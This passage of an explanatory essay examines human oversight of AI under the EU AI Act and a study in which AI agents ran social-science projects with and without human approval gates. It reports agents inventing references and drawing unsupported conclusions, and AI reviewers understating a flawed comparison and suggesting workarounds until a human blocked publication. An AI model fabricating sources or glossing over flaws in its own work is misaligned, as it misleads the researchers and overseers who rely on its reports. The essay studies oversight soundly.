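- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

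Under the Act's 2024 text, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The 2024 text may therefore be out of date, and the latest version of the Act is a safer source for the date that applies to a particular system.

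The abilities on the list are the right ones, but several are hard to supply. Awareness of automation bias is probably the easiest to document, because a company can keep attendance records from training sessions. But the experiments on warnings give little reason to think that awareness alone changes what people accept. Being able to override an output is also of limited use to people who can't tell which outputs to override. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people could override the output on every question, and doing so made them less accurate.

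### Three gates in a research project

Human review looks more valuable in an experiment on social science research. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, carry out research projects from question to finished paper. In 100 runs, the agents worked without interruption and wrote their own code for the data. In another 100, fixed programs did the calculations, and a human researcher had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. Three experts found critical defects, such as invented references or conclusions that the results did not support, in 72% of the uninterrupted runs and 16% of the others.

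Only part of this difference came from human review. In 80 further runs, the researchers varied the approvals and the fixed programs separately. The table gives the share of runs that failed, with 20 runs in each cell.

| | Human approvals | No human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Removing human approvals raised the failure rate by 15 percentage points with fixed programs and by 25 points without fixed programs. Across both cases, 32.5% of runs failed with approvals and 52.5% failed without them. The sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance.

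The scoring also favoured the approvals, because a run counted as a success if the human researcher refused to publish over a flaw. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad papers out of journals, but a reviewer who refused everything would have had no failures. This scoring may also explain why 35% of the runs in the main experiment's supervised group lacked a credible way of establishing cause and effect, when only 16% counted as failures. The study does not report how many sound projects the reviewers turned away, so its results cannot distinguish good judgement from strictness.

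One project shows how a human's refusal to approve a paper can be useful. The agents tried to estimate how a Chinese rural health-insurance scheme affected inflammation in the body by comparing insured rural residents with people in cities. A standard statistical test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, so a later difference could not safely be attributed to the insurance. The AI reviewers at first understated the problem and suggested ways around it, but the human researcher refused to approve the paper.

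That researcher had the training to know what the test meant, a result from a fixed program that the language model could not rewrite, and the authority to stop the project. Many reviewers have none of these. A clerk who approves several hundred AI-written letters a day also formally counts as a human in the loop, but may have only a few seconds for each letter and nothing to compare it with.

A high approval rate could mean that the model is very good or that nobody is reading its outputs, and approval records alone would not show which. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long their reviewers spent or what they looked at. An organisation could find out more by mixing outputs with known errors into the ordinary work, then counting how many of these and how many sound outputs its reviewers reject. This test would cover only errors that someone knew how to plant, so it would leave out the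 kinds that nobody in the organisation can recognise.
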